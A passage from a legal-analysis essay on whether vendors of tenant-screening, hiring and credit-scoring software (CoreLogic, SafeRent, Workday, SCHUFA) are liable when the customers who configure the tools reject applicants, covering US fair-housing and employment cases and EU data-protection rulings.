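Arroyo's most important argument about design was that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by giving landlords fewer screening options, for example by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The judges replied that federal law allows screening companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that making lawful information available does not violate the Fair Housing Act. They reasoned that holding CoreLogic liable because a landlord might have discriminated less without that information would extend liability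 far beyond the first step in the chain of causation.

This reasoning is persuasive for the records themselves, since few companies could safely supply accurate court records if doing so made them liable for every later misuse. But CrimSAFE also gave the landlord a control that turned a pending charge into a "disqualifying" one, and the company kept offering that control after emailing its customers HUD's warning about such exclusions. The judges treated supplying the record and supplying the control as much the same thing. A court could separate them and ask whether the landlord needed the control for any lawful purpose, which the judges did not address. A vendor could fairly answer that a pending charge for a violent crime may matter more than one for shoplifting, and that HUD's guidance does not bind courts.

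The federal government supported Arroyo on the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed jointly with HUD in November 2023, pointed out that landlords could pick only from options CoreLogic had created. It cited an example from Bryant's pretrial ruling: CoreLogic had put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism. A landlord therefore could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in accidents, and only CoreLogic could fix this.

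The government compared screening companies to home insurers. In a 1992 case, a court held that an insurer could make housing unavailable by refusing cover, because lenders would not lend without it. The lenders could have dropped that requirement, but this did not excuse the insurer. The government argued that a bad screening report likewise often ends an application, even though the landlord could ignore it. It said CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant but should not settle the matter, and it asked for a new look at the evidence, including how often landlords departed from CrimSAFE's results.

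The comparison works only in part. An insurer that refuses to cover a house applies its own criteria, whereas CrimSAFE applied WinnResidential's. The appeal judges cited the insurance cases as proof that companies other than landlords can be liable, but still found for CoreLogic. The government's question about overrides was a good one, though, because if landlords almost never depart from a flag, their freedom to do so is little evidence of who controls the outcome. The question can't be answered from either party's figures, as the courts reported them. WinnResidential's searches in 2018 produced 762 flags, about 2.2% of its applicants, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people it accepted anyway.

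### Was the landlord a mere conduit?

Arroyo's lawyers also tried to show that the landlord's decision was not really its own. In the National Housing Law Project's *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), they described how the software changes the default outcome. A clean result ends the criminal check, and the application moves on. After a bad result, the applicant gets no home unless the landlord finds the records, reconsiders and overrides the flag. On this account, a bad report makes housing harder to get even when the landlord makes the final decision.

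The judges thought this standard far too broad, since many people may do things that make housing harder to get. They also rejected the "cat's paw" theory from employment law. In the leading case, a vice-president fired an employee after relying on false complaints from a biased supervisor. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable for the supervisor's bias even though someone else had made the decision. The theory applies only if the decision-maker acts as a "mere conduit" for another person's discriminatory purpose.

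The judges thought WinnResidential was not a conduit for CoreLogic, because CoreLogic had given it accurate information selected by WinnResidential's own criteria. If the screening policy was discriminatory, it had not originated with CoreLogic. The property manager had almost no discretion, but that was because of her employer's settings. The conduit theory would have been stronger if the records had been wrong or if CoreLogic had written the criteria. In the second lawsuit, the tenants said that the screening company had written most of the criteria.

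### A score the landlord could not see into

Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts, in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 that SafeRent calculates from credit history, bankruptcies, unpaid debts and evictions. The score did not account for the voucher. When she offered references from a previous landlord, the management company wrote that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month, in an area with more crime.

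Landlords set the cutoff for this score, according to papers from both sides. Louis and her fellow plaintiffs alleged in their *Amended Complaint* (2022) that landlords chose the minimum score "in consultation with SafeRent" and had to rely on its guidance because they did not know how it calculated the scores. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), which both sides negotiated, refers to "the threshold that the housing provider set". Nobody established how much SafeRent influenced the cutoff, because the case ended before a court could make findings about the consultation.

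The two products gave landlords very different kinds of control. The second column follows the plaintiffs' account, which no court tested at trial.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord chose | Types of offence, severity, look-back periods, access and wording | A minimum score and, if it wished, a range for acceptance with conditions |
| The vendor fixed | The 36 categories and the limits on each setting | The inputs, their weights and the formula |
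| The landlord could see | The full records, unless it restricted access | The score and a recommendation |

SafeRent's lawyers used the same defence as in the CoreLogic case, arguing that the company only screened applicants and left landlords to accept or reject them (Insurance Journal, 2024). Six days after Bryant ruled for CoreLogic, Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The plaintiffs had alleged that landlords could not change the formula, did not know how it worked when they chose a minimum score, and relied on the result. If so, Kelley reasoned, it was plausible that SafeRent "effectively controls" the decision. She did not fault the plaintiffs for being unable to state the weight of each factor, because SafeRent kept the weights secret.

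SafeRent also objected that it had not created the inequalities behind people's credit histories. Kelley wrote that SafeRent had chosen to build those inequalities into its score, whoever had caused them. The plaintiffs had cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. These figures describe consumers in general, not SafeRent's applicants, but Kelley thought they were enough for the claim to proceed.

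Her ruling is much weaker authority than the Second Circuit's. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and Kelley noted that Bryant had ruled after a trial about a different part of the company's business. One fact in the plaintiffs' own account would also have helped SafeRent, because it showed that at least one landlord could override the result. Monica Douglas, the other tenant who sued, was rejected over her score too, but her landlord reversed the decision after she appealed with help from a housing group.

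SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including lawyers' fees, and denied any wrongdoing. For five years, it also had to change what it sold:

- Landlords that use its "affordable" scoring model get a report with the underlying information, but no score and no recommendation to accept or decline.
- Landlords that use its two other models must certify that the applicant does not currently hold a voucher. Without that certificate, they too get a report with no score or recommendation.
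- SafeRent may score voucher holders again if an outside body, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, finds the score valid for them.

The limits leave sizeable gaps. SafeRent does not have to check whether a landlord's certificate is true. It may still pass on ordinary credit scores from other companies, although racial differences in credit scores were central to the complaint. These terms do not protect Black or Hispanic applicants without a voucher.

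Even so, the settlement is relevant to the argument about limiting customers' options. Two years before the Second Circuit declined to hold CoreLogic liable for offering too many options, the company agreed to withhold an option from its customers for one group of applicants. CoreLogic agreed to this to end a lawsuit, so the settlement is not an admission that the law required the change. But it suggests that a screening company can remove a harmful option and stay in business.

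### What the CoreLogic reasoning rewards

Based on the CoreLogic decision, a lawyer could advise a vendor to let the customer fill in the criteria and to give every user full access by default. The lawyer could also advise the vendor to write "record found" instead of "decline", tell the customer to check, and state in the contract that the customer alone must obey housing law.

Some of this helps applicants. Full access lets a landlord see that a "record" is a pending shoplifting charge, and a landlord that writes its own criteria has to think at least briefly about what it wants to exclude. Other items on the list cost the vendor almost nothing and may change nothing for the applicant. The judges counted the instruction to verify in CoreLogic's favour without asking how often landlords followed it. To make such an instruction help applicants, a vendor could require someone to open the record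 before the software produces a rejection letter. Under the decision, it has little legal reason to do so, or to remove a 99-year look-back that its own lawyers would advise customers never to use.

The decision puts the legal risk on landlords instead, which is defensible. WinnResidential had the HUD guidance, a legal department and complete control of the grid. It was the only party that could approve the Arroyos' request at any time. If landlords know they will be held liable for their settings, they may choose less strict ones and ask vendors for better tools. This works less well with small landlords, who have less legal help and are less likely to be worth suing.

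The decision leaves much unsettled about scores with hidden formulas. The judges stressed that WinnResidential had chosen which records were relevant and could read them. A landlord that sets a minimum SafeRent Score of 500 decides how many people to reject, but not what counts against them. Lowering the minimum to 450 lets more people in, but if the formula scores applicants with vouchers too low, they will probably still make up too large a share of those rejected. The landlord cannot correct this by changing the minimum again.

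The first-step rule could still protect the vendor of such a score, since the landlord makes a decision after receiving it. The plaintiffs' best reply would be that this decision adds nothing when the landlord has no information beyond the number, so the landlord really is a conduit. A court outside the Second Circuit, such as Kelley's in Massachusetts, would not have to follow the CoreLogic decision. In Mobley v. Workday, a court is considering a similar defence under employment law. Records of what landlords did after a low score would probably help more than further argument about the word "decision". The vendor's defence would be strong if most landlords reconsidered when asked, as Douglas's did, but weaker if most acted like Louis's landlord, whose only decision was to set a minimum score before she applied.

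## Is a hiring-software company liable when employers configure the screening?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through hiring sites that run on Workday's software, and that every employer turned him down. One was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work on contract. Another rejected his application at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after receiving it. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

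Judge Rita Lin has let the main claims in Mobley v. Workday go ahead, but the case has not reached trial and no court has found that the software discriminates. Workday now relies heavily on the argument that each employer switches on and configures the screening features, so a court would have to judge the decisions one job at a time.

### Can a software company be an employer's agent?

Federal laws against hiring discrimination by race, age or disability apply to employers, and each defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2024), Lin relied on this definition to hold that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. CoreLogic, by contrast, won under a housing law that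 made liability depend on who caused the refusal.

At a hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that sells employers a tool which, without their knowledge, screens out everyone who attended a historically black college. The lawyer agreed that an employer could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. She also cited a 1982 case in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that favoured men, and the court treated the administrator as the employer's agent. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculations.

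Lin rejected two of Mobley's other theories. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a harmful effect is different from intending it. The remaining disparate impact claim requires no proof of motive, so the case can proceed without anyone showing why Workday built its features or made them optional.

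### Rote criteria and the spreadsheet

Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. In her example of the first kind, an employer breaks the law by using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and drop everyone over 40, but the company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent. Neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Lin placed Workday's tools in the second category because, according to Mobley, they use machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others.

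If a hospital hiring a nurse tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the software only applies the hospital's rule. But the hospital can also switch on Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that picks out the skills in the job posting, compares them with those in each application, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The hospital writes the posting and can switch the feature off, but Workday's model determines what counts as a skill and how close a match has to be for each rating.

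Software that learns from an employer's past choices is harder to classify. Mobley's complaint alleges that another product, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours applicants from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers said that it merely connects employers to other companies' AI features. If Mobley is right, the criterion came from the employer's own conduct, but nobody there entered it and they may not have known about it. It would be odd to call this rote, since many employers would refuse to enter such a rule explicitly.

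The speed of the 1:50 a.m. rejection is evidence that no human read the application, but it doesn't show whose criteria the software applied. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, points out that a fast rejection could come from an employer's own minimum qualifications. If an employer requires a licence, the software can reject an applicant without one in a second.

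### Chang's test of decisional weight

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, tries to make Lin's line more precise. Chang proposes asking how much "decisional weight" the vendor's software carries, meaning how far the employer has in practice handed over the decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its algorithm rejects applicants before any human sees them, while one that supplies a database of candidates without scores or filters only provides a tool.

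Products that recommend candidates to recruiters, such as those of HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, fall between these. Whether the vendor is an agent then depends on how recruiters use the recommendations. If they are free to ignore a recommendation but almost never do, it has the same effect as an automatic rejection, and the vendor is an agent. Before plaintiffs have any internal records, they could point to advertisements in which the vendor promises that recruiters will spend less time screening, or to statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

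Chang also has to address the rule in ordinary agency law that an agent acts subject to the principal's control. An employer can't see inside Workday's model, so a vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that the employer keeps the right of control because it can cancel the contract, reconfigure or disable features, and audit or override the results. Chang therefore treats the settings as evidence that Workday is an agent, while Workday cites them as evidence that it decides nothing. Chang's argument fits the legal definition of control but stretches the ordinary meaning, since the hospital can stop the model from ranking nurses but can't choose the criteria it uses to rank them.

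The test makes a vendor's legal status depend on its customers' habits. Suppose two employers use the same Workday feature, and it rates 500 applicants "low" at each. Recruiters at the first interview two of them, and recruiters at the second interview 150. Workday would be an agent of the first employer but probably not of the second. The test is realistic about who makes the decisions, but it gives Workday a reason to demand separate proof for every customer. Chang also thinks liability should follow a whole family of products, which is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on each recruiter's behaviour. A court could perhaps decide for everyone at once whether the model scores older applicants lower, and then decide for each employer how much the scores mattered.

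Another objection is that this kind of liability would cripple software companies. Chang answers that recruiters and staffing agencies have lived with it for decades, and that vendors can use indemnities to divide the cost with employers. The history is somewhat reassuring, but few recruiters have had as many clients as Workday, which says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. And if Workday could use indemnities to make its customers pay for all successful claims, it would have less reason to correct its model.

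Constellation Research, a firm of technology analysts, rejects vendor liability more broadly. It argues that as long as a vendor has implemented the employer's policies, nobody should blame it for bias until AI systems hire without human involvement. But whether Workday's model only implements employers' policies is the point in dispute. Making liability depend on full automation would also let a vendor avoid it whenever a recruiter had to click "reject" on a list the software had already sorted.

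Chang treats some of Mobley's allegations as established, including the claim that Workday rejects applicants autonomously. Workday says its AI recommendations cannot result in a rejection unless the employer takes some action. Under Chang's test, evidence about what recruiters did with low scores could decide the question for or against Workday.

The essay is more convincing on whether the agent theory can survive a change in federal policy. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley's theory in 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025. Chang argues that the withdrawal does little damage because Lin relied on the word "agent" in the statutes, not on the EEOC's reading of them.

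### Configuration as a defence against group claims

US age-discrimination law lets people sue together as a "collective" if they are "similarly situated" and each chooses to join. In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite others to join a nationwide collective. The collective covered applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday had "denied employment recommendations". The legal standard at this stage is lenient, and Workday could ask Lin to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

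Workday objected that there was no common policy to challenge, because its customers could "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the AI features. Lin responded by defining the group to account for those settings. It includes only people with an application that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened with a result other than a recommendation to hire, and only if that result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. It excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer selected, because Workday's software would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

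Workday also argued that a feature's effects would differ between employers. Lin replied that a company-wide promotion policy also has different effects in different regions, and people still challenge such policies together. She added that if the employers' own preferences explain any disparity, evidence about how the system works could show that for the whole group at once.

Two months later Lin extended the group to people screened using HiredScore's features. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that Workday called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform". Lin ruled that HiredScore was part of Workday's platform and left any differences between the scoring algorithms for later.

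Her *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), issued that August, makes joining the case depend on whether an employer used Workday's AI features, a setting applicants never see. People who want to join must list the employers they applied to. An outside administrator then compares the names with Workday's list of customers that used the features, and anyone who applied only to other employers cannot join. Those who join must later prove, from employers' records, that the AI did not recommend them. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that notices could reach hundreds of millions of people.

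In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse permission for broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It argues that because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

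One of its arguments compares outcomes at employers with different settings. The applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens any inference from rejections alone, including Mobley's own hundred, but the comparison could miss harm the features did. If a feature cut older applicants' chances of an interview from 8% to 4%, the share who were rejected or heard nothing would rise only from 92% to 96%, and few applicants could notice. A useful test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants with the feature on and off.

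The plaintiffs answer the job-by-job argument by saying that all the employers share a common policy, which their 2025 motion identified as Workday's screening AI itself. In their latest complaint, filed in March 2026 and quoted by Chang, they say that Workday exercises "delegated authority over the hiring process" by screening, ranking and filtering applicants, and that employers rely on the results. They add that Workday designed, maintained and controlled the tools from its California headquarters.

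An earlier version of the plaintiffs' complaint makes this harder to argue. It alleged that the tools catered to each employer's prejudices and that Workday Assessment Connector learned only from a company's existing staff. If so, a feature could harm older applicants at a company with a young workforce but not elsewhere, as Workday has pointed out. The plaintiffs have a better case against Candidate Skills Match if it works much the same way for every customer. It would help to know how many of the 112 employers changed anything after switching a feature on. If most left it as Workday delivered it, their freedom to configure it had little bearing on how it treated applicants.

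An applicant rejected for one job would rarely find it worthwhile to hire a statistician and sue alone, and a single employer may have too few applicants to reveal a pattern. If adding settings were enough to defeat a group claim, vendors would have a reason to add them whether or not customers used them. But even if separate lawsuits would be expensive, a court can't assume for that reason that 112 employers used the features in the same way.

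Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The age claim also faces a legal challenge unrelated to settings. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, according to Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

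### Who has the evidence?

In May 2026, Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused the plaintiffs' requests for Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the tests protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by saying in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias.

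Beeler had to decide whether Workday controlled its customers' data. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that writes about employment cases, notes that customers own their content under Workday's standard contract. According to HaystackID's *AI Governance*, the plaintiffs pointed out that the same contract lets Workday hand over data under a court order. Beeler decided that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Meanwhile, some subpoenaed employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to resolve the matter together.

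Each ruling has a sensible basis. Companies might test less if opponents could demand every result, and applicants would not want a software vendor taking their files. But together the rulings help Workday argue that the plaintiffs have proved nothing. In November, Workday told Lin that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly at fault, since they seem to have gone months without downloading whole volumes of Workday's documents.

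The secrecy also affects employers. Workday restricted the Candidate Skills Match test results to people who needed them for legal advice, which presumably excluded the customers deciding whether to turn the feature on. Workday may have done the same kind of testing as Harrow, the invented screening company, but Harrow showed its customers the figures.

Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the reports could help show what the company knew about the tools' effects.

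### One model, two cutoffs

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact in hiring if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Courts also consider whether the difference could be due to chance, and an employer can still defend a test that the job requires. The 1978 guidelines don't cover age, so the ratio could serve only as a comparison in the Workday collective action.

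Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for similar jobs, and the vendor's model scores them all. The employer first uses a low cutoff and later raises it.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | 600 (60%) | 480 (48%) | 0.80 |
| Higher cutoff | 400 (40%) | 240 (24%) | 0.60 |

The lower cutoff just satisfies the rule, but the higher one clearly fails it. Raising the cutoff removed a third of the applicants who had passed from group A and half of those from group B. The vendor changed nothing, so it could fairly say that the employer caused the drop from 0.80 to 0.60.

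But the employer raised the cutoff on a scale that the vendor had built. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, they would pass at equal rates wherever the employer set the cutoff. The gap in scores and the higher cutoff were both necessary for the result, so asking which one caused it won't settle who should pay.

The more useful questions are why the scores differ and who could have found out. If the gap comes from something irrelevant, such as the wording older applicants use in their CVs, the vendor should correct the model. If it reflects a skill the job needs, the employer may still have to explain why the job needs so much of it. An employer that hires five people a year will probably never see the pattern in its own figures. A vendor with test data could, like Harrow, show the ratio for each cutoff beside the control.

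Lin's definition of the collective fits this reasoning fairly well. An applicant belongs to the collective if Workday's AI produced a score that was not a recommendation and the employer received it, regardless of where the employer set its cutoff. Workday can still argue later that the employer's choice, not the score, caused the harm.

### Rules that name the vendor or the employer

California law makes it harder for vendors to avoid liability by blaming their customers. In 2024, Lin dismissed a claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination, because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated. The plaintiffs later claimed that Workday was liable as an agent, and in June 2026 she let that claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend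 on its customers' liability. Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore might not have to win against each employer first.

The ruling could apply to applicants well outside California. Lin held that the state's law can cover conduct within its borders wherever the applicant lives. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, Workday did not dispute that it designed and controlled the tools in California. Lin struck out a separate theory, that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add it.

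Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have also defined "agent" to cover anyone who takes over one of an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even if software makes some or all of the decisions. The regulators finished their text after Judge Lin's federal court order and followed it closely, and the plaintiffs' lawyers are paid to argue for the agent theory, so their agreement with Lin is hardly the strong, independent evidence for it that Chang sees. The regulation makes the theory safer in California, but a vendor can still say that an employer which configures the software is exercising the function itself.

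A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, avoids much of this argument. In Kistler v. Eightfold, filed in a California court in January 2026, job applicants sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former head of the EEOC. Chang suggests that they chose these laws because a product that only recommends people has less influence on the hiring decision.

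The Act's duties fall on the company that compiles a report, regardless of who chose the cutoff, so pointing to an employer's settings would be a much weaker defence. The applicants must still show that Eightfold's output is the kind of report the Act covers. Winning would not prove discrimination, though seeing their files might help some applicants find out whether it had happened.

New York City instead puts the main duty on employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for having one. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut also focuses on employers and since October 2026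 has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Few New York employers seem to have published audits. Soon after enforcement began, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. The city defines this narrowly, so an employer that gives the score no more weight than its other criteria can conclude that it needs no audit. When an employer's website has no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or wasn't covered by it.

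The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but the state comptroller criticised its enforcement in a December 2025 audit. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Even a published audit may not show the effect of an employer's settings. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules require the audit to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's cutoff. In the example above, 54% of all applicants pass the lower cutoff, so the median lies just above it and the audit would report a ratio a little under 0.80. An employer using the higher cutoff could publish that figure even though group B passed at only 0.60 times group A's rate.

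## Who makes the credit decision, the scorer or the lender?

Lenders have for decades bought credit scores and applied their own cutoffs. The credit agency, here the vendor, estimates how likely someone is to repay, and the lender decides how much risk to accept. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that the agency can still be the one making an automated decision. US law puts most of the duties on the lender.

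### Why lenders need different cutoffs

Suppose a lender earns a profit of m on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on one that the borrower doesn't. If p is the probability of default, the lender expects to earn (1 − p) × m and to lose p × L. The two are equal, and the lender breaks even, when

p = m / (m + L)

Two lenders can each stand to lose €3,000 on a default but need different cutoffs. If one earns €300 on a repaid loan and the other earns €600, they break even at default probabilities of about 9% and 17%, respectively. An applicant with a 14% chance of default would cost the first lender €162 on average and earn the second €96, so only the second should accept her. An agency that imposed one cutoff on both would push at least one of them into unprofitable loans or unnecessary refusals.

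The lender knows m and L, but it depends on the agency for p. If the agency reports 14% for someone whose real risk is 7%, the first lender turns away a customer it would want. It could loosen its cutoff to accept her, but then it would also accept people whose risk really is 14%. The formula also leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, so a cutoff that is right for the lender can still be harsh on applicants.

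### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%. Taken at face value, that gives her the same 14% risk as the applicant above. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

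Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, companies had generally believed they could avoid this rule by having a person take the final step, as a bank employee did here. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The EU judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

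The judges were partly trying to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could ask the lender, but lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. Each company could truthfully refer her to the other, much as CoreLogic and WinnResidential each pointed to the other over Mikhail Arroyo's application.

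The Second Circuit protected CoreLogic because its customer made a further decision before the harm occurred. The EU judges asked how much the lender's decision depended on SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA would probably have done better under the American test, although the cases involved different duties. CoreLogic faced liability for discrimination, while OQ wanted information and corrections from SCHUFA.

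A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The EU judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. Two years later that court still had not ruled, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, and German legislators were working on a new legal basis for credit scores.

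The judgment makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. Chang's test for hiring software has the same problem. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision at one bank and not at another. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how a lender will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision.

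### Who has to prove that the score mattered?

The judgment gave agencies a strong reason to show that their customers did not depend on the score. SCHUFA told the press that it had spent months preparing with its customers and the great majority could keep using its scores without changing their processes. It described the score as important but usually "not alone decisive" (Basic Thinking, 2023).

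Agencies can also get this assurance by contract. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), Nuremberg's higher regional court (OLG Nürnberg) noted that the agency's contracts barred lenders from relying exclusively on its score. The agency had reported the claimant to three banks as a "very critical risk", with a probability of paying his debts of under 4%. The judges announced that they intended to dismiss his appeal. They thought he had to prove that a particular refusal was based on the score, and they did not expect the agency to help, because it knew no more than he did about how its customers decided. In the two refusals he relied on, the lenders had also received damaging information from the public debtors' register, which may have been enough by itself for them to refuse him.

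Lower courts have been more sympathetic to claimants. According to PayTechLaw, a court in Bayreuth presumed the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. A court in Leipzig thought the mere risk of decisive influence was enough. SCHUFA said it would appeal both rulings.

Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in October 2026, set aside the rulings in four cases and sent the cases back for reconsideration. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether the company's decision about the contract depended decisively on the score. The rulings drew little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the model they concern, but Hubrig (2026),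 in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns that they set a dangerous course.

Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) had already taken a strict view in a case about a mail-order company that looked up a man's score in 2019. A lower court found that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse to let him pay by invoice or in instalments. The scoring agency's lawyers ridiculed the idea that it owed him an explanation because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The high court agreed that the possibility was not enough, and set the ruling aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about him.

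It makes sense that an applicant can demand an explanation only if a decision was made. But to make the agency explain its score, she must first find out how the lender decided, and she usually has no access to the lender's files. If courts put the whole burden of proof on her, they reopen much of the gap that the EU judges wanted to close. A lender could often settle the matter by disclosing the share of applicants below its cutoff that it accepted.

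### Do the assurances change lending?

The clause in the Nuremberg case forbids relying exclusively on the score, whereas the EU judges asked whether the lender relied on it strongly. A lender could refuse everyone below its cutoff on the score alone and check the income of everyone above it. It could still truthfully say that it never grants a loan on the score alone.

PayTechLaw warns lenders that Article 22 may apply if they use the score as a knockout criterion in this way. It advises lenders that want to avoid this to show that they assessed the whole application and to record how much weight they gave the score. For large loans, the assessment is probably genuine. German law requires lenders to consider matters such as income and assets, and the Nuremberg judges thought these usually mattered most. A genuine assessment is less likely for small purchases on credit. A shop has little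 reason to pay someone to read bank statements before it sells a €60 pair of shoes, and PayTechLaw says it is disputed how much weight the law requires lenders to give other factors in such cases.

The assurances seem to have changed mostly paperwork, since SCHUFA said it expected the great majority of customers to carry on as before. Those customers had probably relied heavily on the score, given the finding that banks refused low scorers in almost all cases. SCHUFA doesn't know how its customers decide, so it can't check whether they keep their promises. SafeRent's settlement has the same weakness, because the company doesn't have to verify its landlords' certificates about housing vouchers.

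A regulator could test a lender's assurance by comparing the share of applicants just below the cutoff that the lender accepted before and after giving it. If the share stayed at two in 100, the lender's practice hasn't changed. If it rose to 15 in 100, somebody is probably reading the applications. It would also help to know whether the reviewer has enough information to disagree with the score. The Nuremberg judges required the reviewer to have that information, though they were satisfied with one who only picks out implausible results.

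### Two regulators and a new score

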